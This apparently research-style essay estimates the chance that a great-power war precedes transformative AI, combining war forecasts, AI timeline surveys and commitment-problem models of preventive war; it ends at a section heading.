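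According to *US intelligence on alarm* (Williams, 2026), which recounts a Wall Street Journal story, American intelligence agencies thought until the start of 2026 that Russia was unlikely to act directly against a NATO country. By August, they reportedly thought Russia might test the alliance between that autumn and 2029, most probably with cyberattacks or unidentified armed groups. They considered an open incursion unlikely but expected the risk to grow. In October, *Is Russia Preparing To Attack The Baltics?* (Cerimagic, 2026) found no signs of an imminent conventional invasion.

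The fighting could be heavy even if Russia gained little. UA.News' *A military simulation modeled a Russian Federation offensive against Estonia in 2029* summarises a war game by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. In the game, Russian forces crossed the Narva River and took about 135 square kilometres, or 0.3% of Estonia, while the defenders held every major town. After three days, some Estonian and allied units had about a third of their fighting strength left.

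Under Clare's definition, such a battle would be a great-power war only if Americans fought, and the purpose of limiting an attack would be to keep them out. Britain and France might well fight, but they are great powers only on the longer lists. Russia is therefore more likely to attack a NATO country than to start a great-power war. The gap between the two probabilities may be wide, and its size depends on American commitment to NATO. In the Atlantic Council survey, 39% of respondents expected the United States to have given up its central role in the alliance by 2036.

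A war could also start without either side choosing it. According to the 2025 American threat assessment, quoted in a Belfer Center comparison of recent editions, Russia's aims in Ukraine had increased the risk of unintended escalation with NATO.

### What current forecasts imply

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare when converted to an average annual risk, which is the constant yearly chance that would produce the forecast probability over the time remaining. If P is the forecast probability and n is the number of years left, the annual risk is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

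Metaculus' 22% chance of a world war before 2050 works out to about 1% a year. Two of the other forecasts below come from lists of related questions on Metaculus pages. *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (Metaculus, 2025) listed the forecast on fighting between the United States and China, and *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (Metaculus user casens, 2022) listed the one on a blockade. Manifold users quote Metaculus as defining an invasion as China having sent at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule.

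| Event | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Chance | Average annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World war with over 10 million deaths, before 2050 | September 2026 | About 3,300 | 22% | 1.1% |
| US–China fighting with at least 100 deaths, before 2050 | October 2025 | 87 | 49% | 2.7% |
| Full-scale invasion of Taiwan, before 2028 | November 2025 | 886 | 10% | 5% |
| Full-scale blockade of Taiwan, before 2030 | November 2025 | 90 | 40% | 12% |
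| Full-scale blockade of Taiwan, before 2035 | November 2025 | 90 | 70% | 12% |

The first two forecasts differ mainly because of the number of deaths they require. A clash between two warships could kill 100 sailors in an afternoon, and both governments could then step back. To count as a world war, a conflict must kill at least 10 million people and involve a large share of the world's economy or population. Under the rules of Manifold's *When will "World War Three" start?*, which are copied from Metaculus, a country is involved if it suffers or causes at least 1,000 deaths. By that test, a war between Russia and most of NATO could qualify without China.

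Even so, the two numbers are hard to reconcile. If every world war began with fighting between the United States and China, nearly half of all clashes with 100 deaths would have to become wars with 10 million deaths. About one in five full-scale great-power wars became a world war, and the share for small naval clashes should be lower. Either forecasters think escalation is much more likely than it used to be, or they see a lot of danger outside the US–China rivalry, or one of the forecasts is wrong. The two groups of forecasters also differ greatly in size, and the world-war forecast fluctuates. It was 25% in June 2026, according to an earlier copy of the Metaculus page.

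The Taiwan forecasts imply that most blockades would not lead to American and Chinese deaths on any scale. They also predate the intelligence assessments of 2026, so their 10% chance of an invasion before 2028 is probably too high now. Other forecasters were already far less worried. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) reported a consensus in November 2025 of a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. That is about 2% a year, compared with 12% for a blockade alone on Metaculus. The Metaculus blockade forecasts imply roughly the same yearly risk before and after 2030, which suggests that the two groups disagreed about the level of risk, not that nearly all the danger lay beyond the first six months.

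Surveys produce more alarming numbers. More than 40% of the Atlantic Council's experts expected a world war within ten years, defined as a conflict on several fronts among great powers. About 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50% two years earlier. The share of people who expect an event is not the same as its probability, so these results shouldn't be read as annual risks of about 5% for a world war and 11% for an attack on Taiwan. If everyone surveyed thought a world war was 30% likely, none of them should have said they expected one, while at 60% all of them should have.

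The general public is even more pessimistic. Cyprus Mail's *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely* cites a Politico poll from February 2026 in which 40% to 46% of people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany thought a world war likely within five years. The rise in such answers may be a useful sign of tension, but they deserve much less weight as estimates of risk than forecasts from people who give a probability and are later scored on it.

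Scored forecasts can also go wrong because of how a question defines its terms. Barnett's question about the next great-power war closed in April 2024, apparently because Ukraine's military budget had made it count as a great power. The timing fits, since the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute released figures within a day of the closing date that ranked Ukraine eighth in the world for military spending. The median answer from the question's 153 forecasters was July 2035. Even a forecaster who had judged relations between Washington, Beijing and Moscow perfectly would have been wrong by years.

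The replacement question avoids this problem but has other weaknesses. An October 2024 copy of a Metaculus page showed a median answer of March 2042, which later moved to April 2045. Only 19 people contributed to the later answer, and their combined forecast ranged from 2035 to 2069.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

No one has a proven record of forecasting great-power wars, because there have been too few wars to test forecasts against. If one forecaster puts the risk at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%, the chance of twenty years without a war is 82% on the first estimate and 54% on the second. Twenty years of peace would therefore be barely enough evidence to prefer the first estimate.

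*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest available test. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and non-specialists how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether particular borders would change, through secession, force or negotiation. The last deadline passed in 2022.

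The researchers used Brier scores, which square the gap between a forecast and what happened. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057, so expertise helped even decades ahead. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092). Both groups still beat a simple rule that assigned every country the average rate of change. Errors on borders grew about two and a half times faster with longer deadlines than errors on nuclear weapons did.

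Border disputes are more like great-power war than nuclear programmes are, because one leader's decision can change a border, as happened in Ukraine, while a nuclear programme takes years and leaves traces. This similarity suggests that long-range war forecasts contain some information, but that a specialist's forecast is not necessarily better than a well-informed amateur's. On average, the forecasters underestimated how often borders would change, but this was statistically clear only for the five-year forecasts.

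There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. On that scale, annual risks of 1% and 3% would look the same over a single year. Tetlock also chose events that were uncommon but not extremely rare. Over 25 years, the answer turned out to be yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

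People also tend to underestimate how quickly a small risk builds up over time, and this may affect forecasts of world war. On a question listed alongside Barnett's, 415 forecasters put the chance of a world war before 2151 at 60%. That is about 0.7% a year, compared with the 1.1% implied for the years before 2050. Forecasters may expect the world to become safer after mid-century. They may also be reluctant to give a number as high as 75%, which is roughly what 1.1% a year would produce by 2151.

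A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, even over a short period. In Metaculus' *Armed conflict in the South China Sea by 2019?*, 119 forecasters gave a 22% chance of conflict, and none occurred. When a good forecaster gives an event a 22% chance, it should fail to happen about four times in five.

### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

Forecasts about Taiwan and NATO cover the most closely watched dangers, but a great-power war could also start somewhere that gets less attention, as the First World War did with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) breaks the direct route from a smaller conflict to a great-power war into four factors, which are multiplied together: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers back opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate,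 and how often nobody defuses it.

They don't put numbers on these, but an invented example shows that the success rate of diplomacy matters most. Suppose ten smaller conflicts start each year, and great powers take opposite sides in one of them. One in five of those leads to a dangerous confrontation, and diplomacy defuses 95% of confrontations. The risk of great-power war is then 1% a year. If diplomacy worked 90% of the time instead, the risk would double to 2%.

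Kempkey and colleagues see several places where this could happen now. In the South China Sea, Chinese vessels harass Philippine ships near Second Thomas Shoal, and a treaty commits the United States to defend the Philippines. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, now have the United States and China as rival patrons. At least six outside states have intervened in Sudan's civil war, and a planned Russian naval base there would bring Russian and American warships close together in the Red Sea.

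The Cold War is the strongest evidence against the worry that proxy wars lead to direct war between the powers backing them. The superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of wars, and none led to a war between them. Arming someone else can also help a government avoid a direct fight, because it can pursue limited aims while denying its involvement. Russia did this in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much more serious only after it openly sent in its own army in 2022.

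Kempkey and colleagues reply that the Cold War record reflects good crisis management, sometimes only just good enough, rather than low risk. The United States raised its nuclear alert level during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. Promises to defend an ally were also unreliable deterrents. Paul Huth studied 58 cases in which a great power made one and found that the other side escalated anyway in 41% of them.

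A record of zero is consistent with either reading. If there had been forty such wars, each with a 3% chance of leading to a superpower war, there would still have been about a 30% chance that none of them would. The count is also zero only if we exclude the Korean War, which began as a civil war and grew into more than two years of fighting between Chinese and American soldiers.

The things that kept Cold War crises under control may work less well in future. Leaders usually had hours to decide, direct lines of communication, and a rough understanding of what the other side would not tolerate. Kempkey and colleagues worry that autonomous weapons could attack a great power's forces by mistake, and that fabricated images and reports could mislead leaders in a crisis, though they accept that AI might also improve early warning. Overall, they think smaller wars are somewhat likely to raise the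 risk of great-power war through this route, but perhaps not by much.

Smaller wars can also raise the risk without directly drawing in other countries, by damaging trust and giving armies somewhere to test new weapons. There were 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues think the war in Ukraine has turned China, Russia, Iran and North Korea into a coordinated group that shares military technology and battlefield lessons. But ThePrint reports that American intelligence agencies, in their March 2026 assessment, described those relationships as limited and mostly between pairs of countries. If the agencies are right, a war with one of the four is less likely to bring in the others.

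## How a longer wait adds to the chance of war

Suppose transformative AI arrives in exactly ten years and the annual risk of great-power war is 1%. (Both figures are illustrative, as are all the risks of war in this section except Stephen Clare's.) The chance of ten years without such a war is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance that war comes first.

A war can start on any day, though, so it is slightly more accurate to divide each year into very short periods and spread the risk across them. As the periods shrink, the result approaches a simple formula:

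chance of war first = 1 − exp(−hT)

If the annual risk of great-power war is constant, the chance that war comes before transformative AI is 1 − exp(−hT), where h is the annual risk, T is the wait in years, and exp(−hT) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −hT. At a risk of 1% a year, that chance is 2.0% for a wait of two years, 9.5% for ten and 18.1% for twenty.

Doubling a short wait almost doubles the chance of war. Each additional year adds less than the one before, because war is more likely to have already begun. At 1% a year, the chance of war over seventy years is about 50%, rather than the 70% given by multiplying the two numbers.

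The 1% annual risk is an assumption. Clare estimates from the historical record that there is a 35% chance the risk is 2% a year and a 65% chance it is 0.4%. For a ten-year wait, the formula gives an 18.1% chance of war at the higher risk and 3.9% at the lower one, for a weighted average of about 9%. The same method gives about 3% for three years and 17% for twenty.

The formula should be applied to each of the two risks separately and the results averaged. Averaging the risks first, to 0.96% a year, overstates the chance of war during a long wait. Over the 77 years in Clare's forecast, it would give a 52% chance, compared with Clare's 45%. Averaging first ignores that years of peace are evidence that the risk was low all along. After twenty peaceful years, the probability that the yearly risk is 2% would fall from 35% to 28%, and the average risk for the next year would fall from 0.96% to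 0.85%.

The debate about the Long Peace therefore matters much more to people who expect a long wait. The two theories' estimates of the chance of war differ by less than five percentage points over three years (5.8% against 1.2%), but by about 25 points over twenty years (33% against 8%).

### When the arrival date is uncertain

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so the calculation has to cover every plausible date. We multiply the probability of each date by the chance that a war would start before it, then add up the results. The following example assumes a 1% risk of war each year and uses the timeline of someone who thinks AI will probably arrive soon but isn't sure.

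| Wait | Probability of this wait | Chance of war during it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 60% | 2.0% | 1.2 points |
| 10 years | 25% | 9.5% | 2.4 points |
| 30 years | 15% | 25.9% | 3.9 points |
| All cases | 100% | | 7.5% |

The median wait is two years, and using it alone would give a 2.0% chance of war first. The correct chance is nearly four times as high, and more than half of it comes from the 30-year case, which this person considers unlikely.

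The mean wait, 8.2 years in this example, is a much better guide and gives a 7.9% chance of war. That is slightly too high because the chance of war grows more slowly as the wait gets longer. But forecasters usually publish medians, and the mean doesn't help someone who thinks transformative AI may never arrive. For the case where it never arrives, the relevant number is the chance that a great-power war ever happens.

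Small changes to the long end of a forecast can matter more than large changes to its middle. If this person moved ten percentage points of probability from the 2-year case to the 30-year case, the chance of war before transformative AI would rise by 2.4 points. Lengthening the 2-year case to 6 years would have about the same effect.

Replacing the 1% with Clare's two possible risks, 2% and 0.4%, changes the total only slightly, to 6.8%. But the total would be 13.7% if the risk were definitely 2% and 3.2% if it were definitely 0.4%, so uncertainty about the risk of war matters at least as much here as uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive.

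There is a shortcut if AI also has a constant chance of arriving each year:

chance of war first = war rate / (war rate + AI rate)

If the rate of great-power war is 1% a year and the rate of transformative AI arriving is 9% a year, war comes first in one case out of ten. This chance doesn't depend on how long the wait turns out to be, because at every moment the next event is nine times as likely to be AI as war.

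The shortcut can mislead because AI doesn't arrive at random in this way. A constant rate means that someone who has already waited ten years should expect to wait just as long again, whereas most forecasters think progress is building towards something. The error can go in either direction:

- A constant AI rate with a median wait of two years works out at about 35% a year, which makes the chance of war first 2.8%. The example above has the same median but a 7.5% chance, because it gives much more weight to a very long wait.
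- If AI were certain to arrive in exactly ten years, the chance of war first would be 9.5%. A constant AI rate with a median of ten years gives 12.6%, because it includes long waits that can't happen.

The shortcut also fails if the risk of war changes over time, or if either event affects the other. For example, a government might start a war because AI is close, and a war might delay AI.

### When the risk of war changes over time

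If the annual risk changes, we can add up the risk for each year and use the total in place of hT. Suppose a crisis raises the risk to 2% a year for four years, and it then falls to 0.5% a year. The total over ten years is 4 × 2% + 6 × 0.5% = 11%, so the chance of war is 1 − exp(−0.11), or 10.4%.

The approach of transformative AI might also create its own risk of war. Suppose that as it gets close, there is a one-off 5% chance that a frightened government starts a war to stop a rival from getting it. The world then has to avoid war both during the wait and at this last stage, so the chance that war comes first is 1 − 0.95 × exp(−hT).

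| Risk of war | 2-year wait | 10-year wait | 20-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 2% a year for four years, then 0.5% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 14.8% |
| 1% every year, plus a one-off 5% as AI gets close | 6.9% | 14.0% | 22.2% |

If the yearly risk of war is constant, a great-power war is about nine times as likely during a 20-year wait as during a 2-year wait. The ratio is less than four if most of the risk comes early, and about three if the approach of transformative AI adds a one-off risk.

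Including the one-off risk from AI's approach hardly changes how much a delay adds to the chance of war. Waiting twenty years instead of two adds 16.1 percentage points under constant risk and 15.3 points when the one-off risk is included. But the one-off risk makes a short wait look less safe. On these numbers, it accounts for about 70% of the danger in a two-year wait, so even an immediate breakthrough would leave most of that danger.

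The timing of a crisis matters most to people with short timelines. Suppose the four dangerous years began after two calm ones, with a risk of 0.5% a year before and after the crisis. The chances of war over ten and twenty years would be the same as in the table's second row, but the chance over two years would fall from 3.9% to 1.0%. This later crisis is closer to what American officials expect for Taiwan, which is low danger in 2027 and rising danger from 2028.

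*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and transition risks, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, comes from being in a dangerous condition, so it grows the longer the condition lasts. A transition risk, which McAleese also calls a step risk, comes from going through a particular change, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Waiting longer before the change doesn't by itself increase this risk.

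Ordinary great-power rivalry is a state risk, though its level varies over time. The one-off 5% in the table is a transition risk. McAleese and Bostrom were concerned with catastrophes that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, but the distinction between state and transition risks applies equally well to wars that most people would survive.

The risk that AI's approach adds may not fit neatly into either category. Governments won't all realise at the same moment that transformative AI is near, and the period of alarm could last for years. If alarm adds 1% a year, five years of it would add about 5% and ten years nearly 10%. A delay would increase this added risk if it came during the period of alarm, but not if it came before anyone was worried.

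### When forecasters expect AI to arrive

AI forecasts have changed quickly in late 2026, largely because of a report published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is.

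The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- A superhuman AI researcher is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027.
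- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually everything and can do all white-collar work. They put the chance of this before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The second milestone is closer to transformative AI. The first matters because a superhuman AI researcher could speed up everything that follows.

These forecasts changed a lot in three months. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. If the chance of great-power war is 1% a year, moving that median to 2027 reduces the chance that war comes first from about 4% to about 1%.

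Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate the date. Simple extrapolations of recent trends mostly pointed to the second half of 2027, with one giving mid-2028. They also inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, their main model gave a median of February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on the same report. METR would not have been surprised by overall progress at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4%, so either AI has moved much faster than expected or the estimate of the speed-up is too high.

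Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, also expects a short wait. In October 2026, he said AGI could arrive in two to three years, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) takes to mean 2028 or 2029. In January he had said five to ten years. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to get governments and the public to take AI more seriously, so the exact numbers should be treated with a little caution.

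In remarks quoted in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus 2026), Hassabis said that AGI must have every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity to come up with something like general relativity. He would also require physical skills, so transformative AI may well arrive before AGI as he defines it.

His co-founder Shane Legg distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the mental tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). In late 2025 he expected full AGI to follow minimal AGI by three to six years.

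Legg's forecast has been unusually stable. In 2011, he publicly gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* (2023). In September 2026, he was still comfortable with 50% for minimal AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (2026).

Broader groups of experts expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round held in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

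- it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expected year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median year was 2047. These dates could be somewhat later than the arrival of AGI itself, because a majority would first have to agree that it existed.

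AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published in leading AI journals and at leading conferences. Its latest results date from December 2024 but came out in September 2026 (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). The 1,580 researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence). In the 2016 survey, the date was 2061. Most of that change had happened by 2023, and new wording can't explain it, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used almost the same questions as the 2016 survey.

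When the latest survey asked about the automation of every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2098. This is very odd, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though wording and definitions may explain part of it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, on the 2023 survey, also reports separate answers for tasks and occupations. The forecast wait can therefore differ by more than half a century depending on which question is used.

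It is also hard to know which way the sample is biased. Only about 10% of those invited replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. But the survey's organisers think it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

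A smaller survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026 found much shorter expected waits, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. The survey defined AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Even if AGI already exists by this definition, a war could still come before transformative AI.

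### What the forecasts imply about war

The table turns these dates into waits, counted from the end of 2026 to the end of the year given. The last column shows the chance that a war would start during each wait if the risk were a constant 1% a year.

| Forecast | What arrives | Date | Wait | Chance of war first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Up to 1 year | Up to 1% |
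| Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | 2 years | 2% |
| Hassabis | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 | 2–3 years | 2–3% |
| Legg | Full AGI, if minimal AGI arrives in 2028 | 2031–2034 | 5–8 years | 5–8% |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | 16 years | 15% |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | 21 years | 19% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 24 years | 21% |
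| AI Impacts survey | All occupations automatable | 2098 | 72 years | 51% |

These figures are rough because each uses a single date or range instead of a full distribution. For the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, we can approximate the distribution. Multiplying their answers by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives roughly a one-in-five chance to each of five periods: up to 2039, 2040 to 2050, 2051 to 2065, 2066 to 2099, and later or never. If we use the midpoint of each of the first four periods and count only the years before 2100 for the last, the chance that war comes before AGI is about 29%, compared with 21% using the median year alone.

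Different definitions explain only some of the disagreement between the short and long forecasts. Hassabis's definition is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet his date is about two decades earlier. Timing may explain a little more, since both large surveys took place before METR's report. But most of the gap seems to be a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

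Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

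If the same pattern held for longer forecasts, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, and the chance that war comes first would be between 2% and 9%. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for longer forecasts, and a forecaster can be too cautious about the next year and a half but still be right that the last steps will take decades.

There is also evidence for a longer wait. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of task AI could complete, measured by how long a person would need. In OpenAI's real work, the length of task AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's test results would suggest. Naam thinks this is because tests favour tidy problems that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

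This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, which are based on scores on well-specified tests. AI could be improving very quickly at such tests and more slowly at messy work. If so, the time between a superhuman AI researcher and AI that can do most people's jobs might be longer than Lifland and colleagues expect. But Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published it. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's forecasts, goes further and expects no AGI this decade.

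Many of these forecasts assume that no major disruption occurs. Legg said in 2023 that AGI was possible within a few decades as long as nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a 50% date of 2047 from its 2023 survey, assuming that science continues undisrupted. Such forecasts suit this calculation because finding the chance that war comes first requires an estimate of when AI would arrive without a war. A forecast that already allowed for delays caused by war would make the wait look too long, and so would count part of the risk twice.

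Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. That assumption is less helpful, because a slowdown could happen without a war and would leave more time for one. If a slowdown is likely, the waits used should be longer than theirs.

Someone who takes all this evidence seriously might reach a view like the earlier example, in which AI probably arrives within about two years but has a 15% chance of taking 30. The chance that war comes first would then be about 7%, mostly from the possibility that Hassabis, Legg and the AI Futures Project are badly wrong.

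Among the short forecasts, a difference of a year or two could matter more than the table suggests. In the delayed crisis described earlier, the risk of war is 0.5% a year through 2028 and 2% a year for the next four years. The chance that war comes first is then 0.5% if AI arrives at the end of 2027, 3% if it arrives at the end of 2029, and about 9.5% if it arrives at the end of 2034, the later end of Legg's range for full AGI.

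## Why the approach of transformative AI could provoke a war

Suppose the Chinese government believed that the United States was a year away from an AI system that would let it dominate every other country. American leaders could promise not to use the system that way, but nobody could enforce the promise once they had the system. China might then prefer to fight while it still had a chance of winning. The same could happen with the countries reversed.

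This is the main reason to think the approach of transformative AI could make war more likely. The added danger, or AI-provoked risk, matters most on short timelines.

### The commitment problem

Wars destroy lives and wealth that both sides could have kept, so there is almost always some deal that both would prefer. If one state has a 70% chance of winning a war over a disputed region, both would usually do better if that state took about 70% of the region without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that rational governments fight anyway mainly for two reasons. One is that each side hides its strength and resolve, so the two may disagree about who would win. The other is the commitment problem, in which a state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use that power later, so a rival may prefer to fight now.

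Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits each year, and one of them is getting stronger. Either can go to war to secure a permanent share, but war destroys some of the benefits. To keep the peace until it is strong, the rising state has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival could expect from fighting now. It can give up all of this year's benefits, but it can't credibly promise to keep giving up large shares once it could get more by fighting. If the most it can credibly offer is too little, its rival attacks, even though both governments fully understand the situation.

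In Powell's notation, state 1 is rising and state 2 is declining. M1(t) and M2(t) are what each could secure by fighting at time t, B is the value of all present and future benefits, and δ is how much a state values next year's benefits compared with this year's. War breaks out if:

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

The left side is how much the rising state's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, or what the two states save by not fighting.

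Fearon's version of preventive war gives a simpler condition. Let p be the rising state's present chance of winning, Δ the coming increase in that chance, and d the share of the benefits that war destroys. If state 2 fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) of the benefits each year. If it waits, state 1 will later insist on at least what it could then win, (p + Δ)(1 − d), and state 2 can keep no more than the rest. As long as both states care enough about the future, state 2 is sure to prefer fighting now if:

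Δ(1 − d) > d

In an invented example, the benefits are worth 100 a year, each state has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20% of the benefits. The declining state can expect 40 a year if it fights now, which is half of the remaining 80. If its rival's chance of winning is about to rise to 90%, the rival will soon be able to expect 72 from fighting and will leave the declining state at most 28, so the declining state is better off attacking now. If the rival's chance will rise only to 60%, the declining state can keep up to 52 and is better off waiting. Attacking and waiting are equally good for the declining state if the rival's chance will rise by 25 percentage points, to 75%.

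The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose both states value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, which makes 40 a year forever worth 400 today. If the rival's chance of winning jumps from 50% to 90% within a year, the best it can offer is all 100 this year and 28 a year afterwards. That is worth only 352, which is less than 400, so the declining state attacks. If the same rise takes ten years, the declining state loses little by waiting another year, because it could still fight then at nearly the same odds. An offer of about 69 this year is enough to make it wait, and smaller offers keep the peace after that.

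In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell concedes that the condition seems to require a very large shift in power, and that states can often offset a shift by spending more on weapons. This is good reason to doubt that ordinary economic growth causes many preventive wars. China has been catching up with the United States for decades, which has left plenty of time to adjust. Superintelligence is one of the few developments that might change a state's chance of winning a war by 25 percentage points or more in a year.

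### What would make an attack worthwhile

For his condition, Powell assumes that the shift in power is certain and that a war would settle the matter for good. Neither assumption holds for AI, because a government may doubt that its rival is close to a breakthrough, and an attack on data centres might only delay the breakthrough.

A simple extension, which isn't in Powell's article, allows for both kinds of doubt. Let b be the government's confidence that the shift is coming and s the chance that an attack would stop it. If a failed attack leaves the government fighting at the new, worse odds, then attacking is better when:

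b × s × Δ > d / (1 − d)

The table applies this to some invented cases, all starting from even odds.

| Rise in rival's chance of winning | Belief that it is coming | Chance an attack stops it | Share destroyed by war | Expected rise prevented | Rise needed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 100% | 100% | 20% | 40 points | 25 points | Attack |
| 10 points | 100% | 100% | 20% | 10 points | 25 points | Wait |
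| 40 points | 50% | 100% | 20% | 20 points | 25 points | Wait |
| 40 points | 100% | 50% | 20% | 20 points | 25 points | Wait |
| 40 points | 100% | 100% | 50% | 40 points | 100 points | Wait |
| 50 points | 50% | 50% | 10% | 12.5 points | 11 points | Attack |

When a government expects to lose a lot in a war, moderate doubt about either the technology or the attack is enough to deter it from attacking. In the last row, though, the government gives the attack only a 25% chance of preventing a real threat, and still does better by attacking because it expects to lose little. This is why methods with low expected losses, such as hacking and sabotage, are worrying.

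The fifth row seems to rule out nuclear war, but it assumes that a later war would be just as destructive as one fought now. On that assumption, if a war would destroy half of everything, no possible shift is large enough to justify starting one, because a 50% chance of winning can rise by only 50 points. But if superintelligence let a state win without suffering any damage, its rival could end up with nothing if it waited. Fighting now, with a 50% chance of keeping half the benefits, would then look better. (The model has no outcome worse than losing everything, whereas most leaders would probably prefer a humiliating peace to annihilation.) The size of the danger therefore depends heavily on whether AI could neutralise nuclear weapons.

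### Why some researchers think the risk is high

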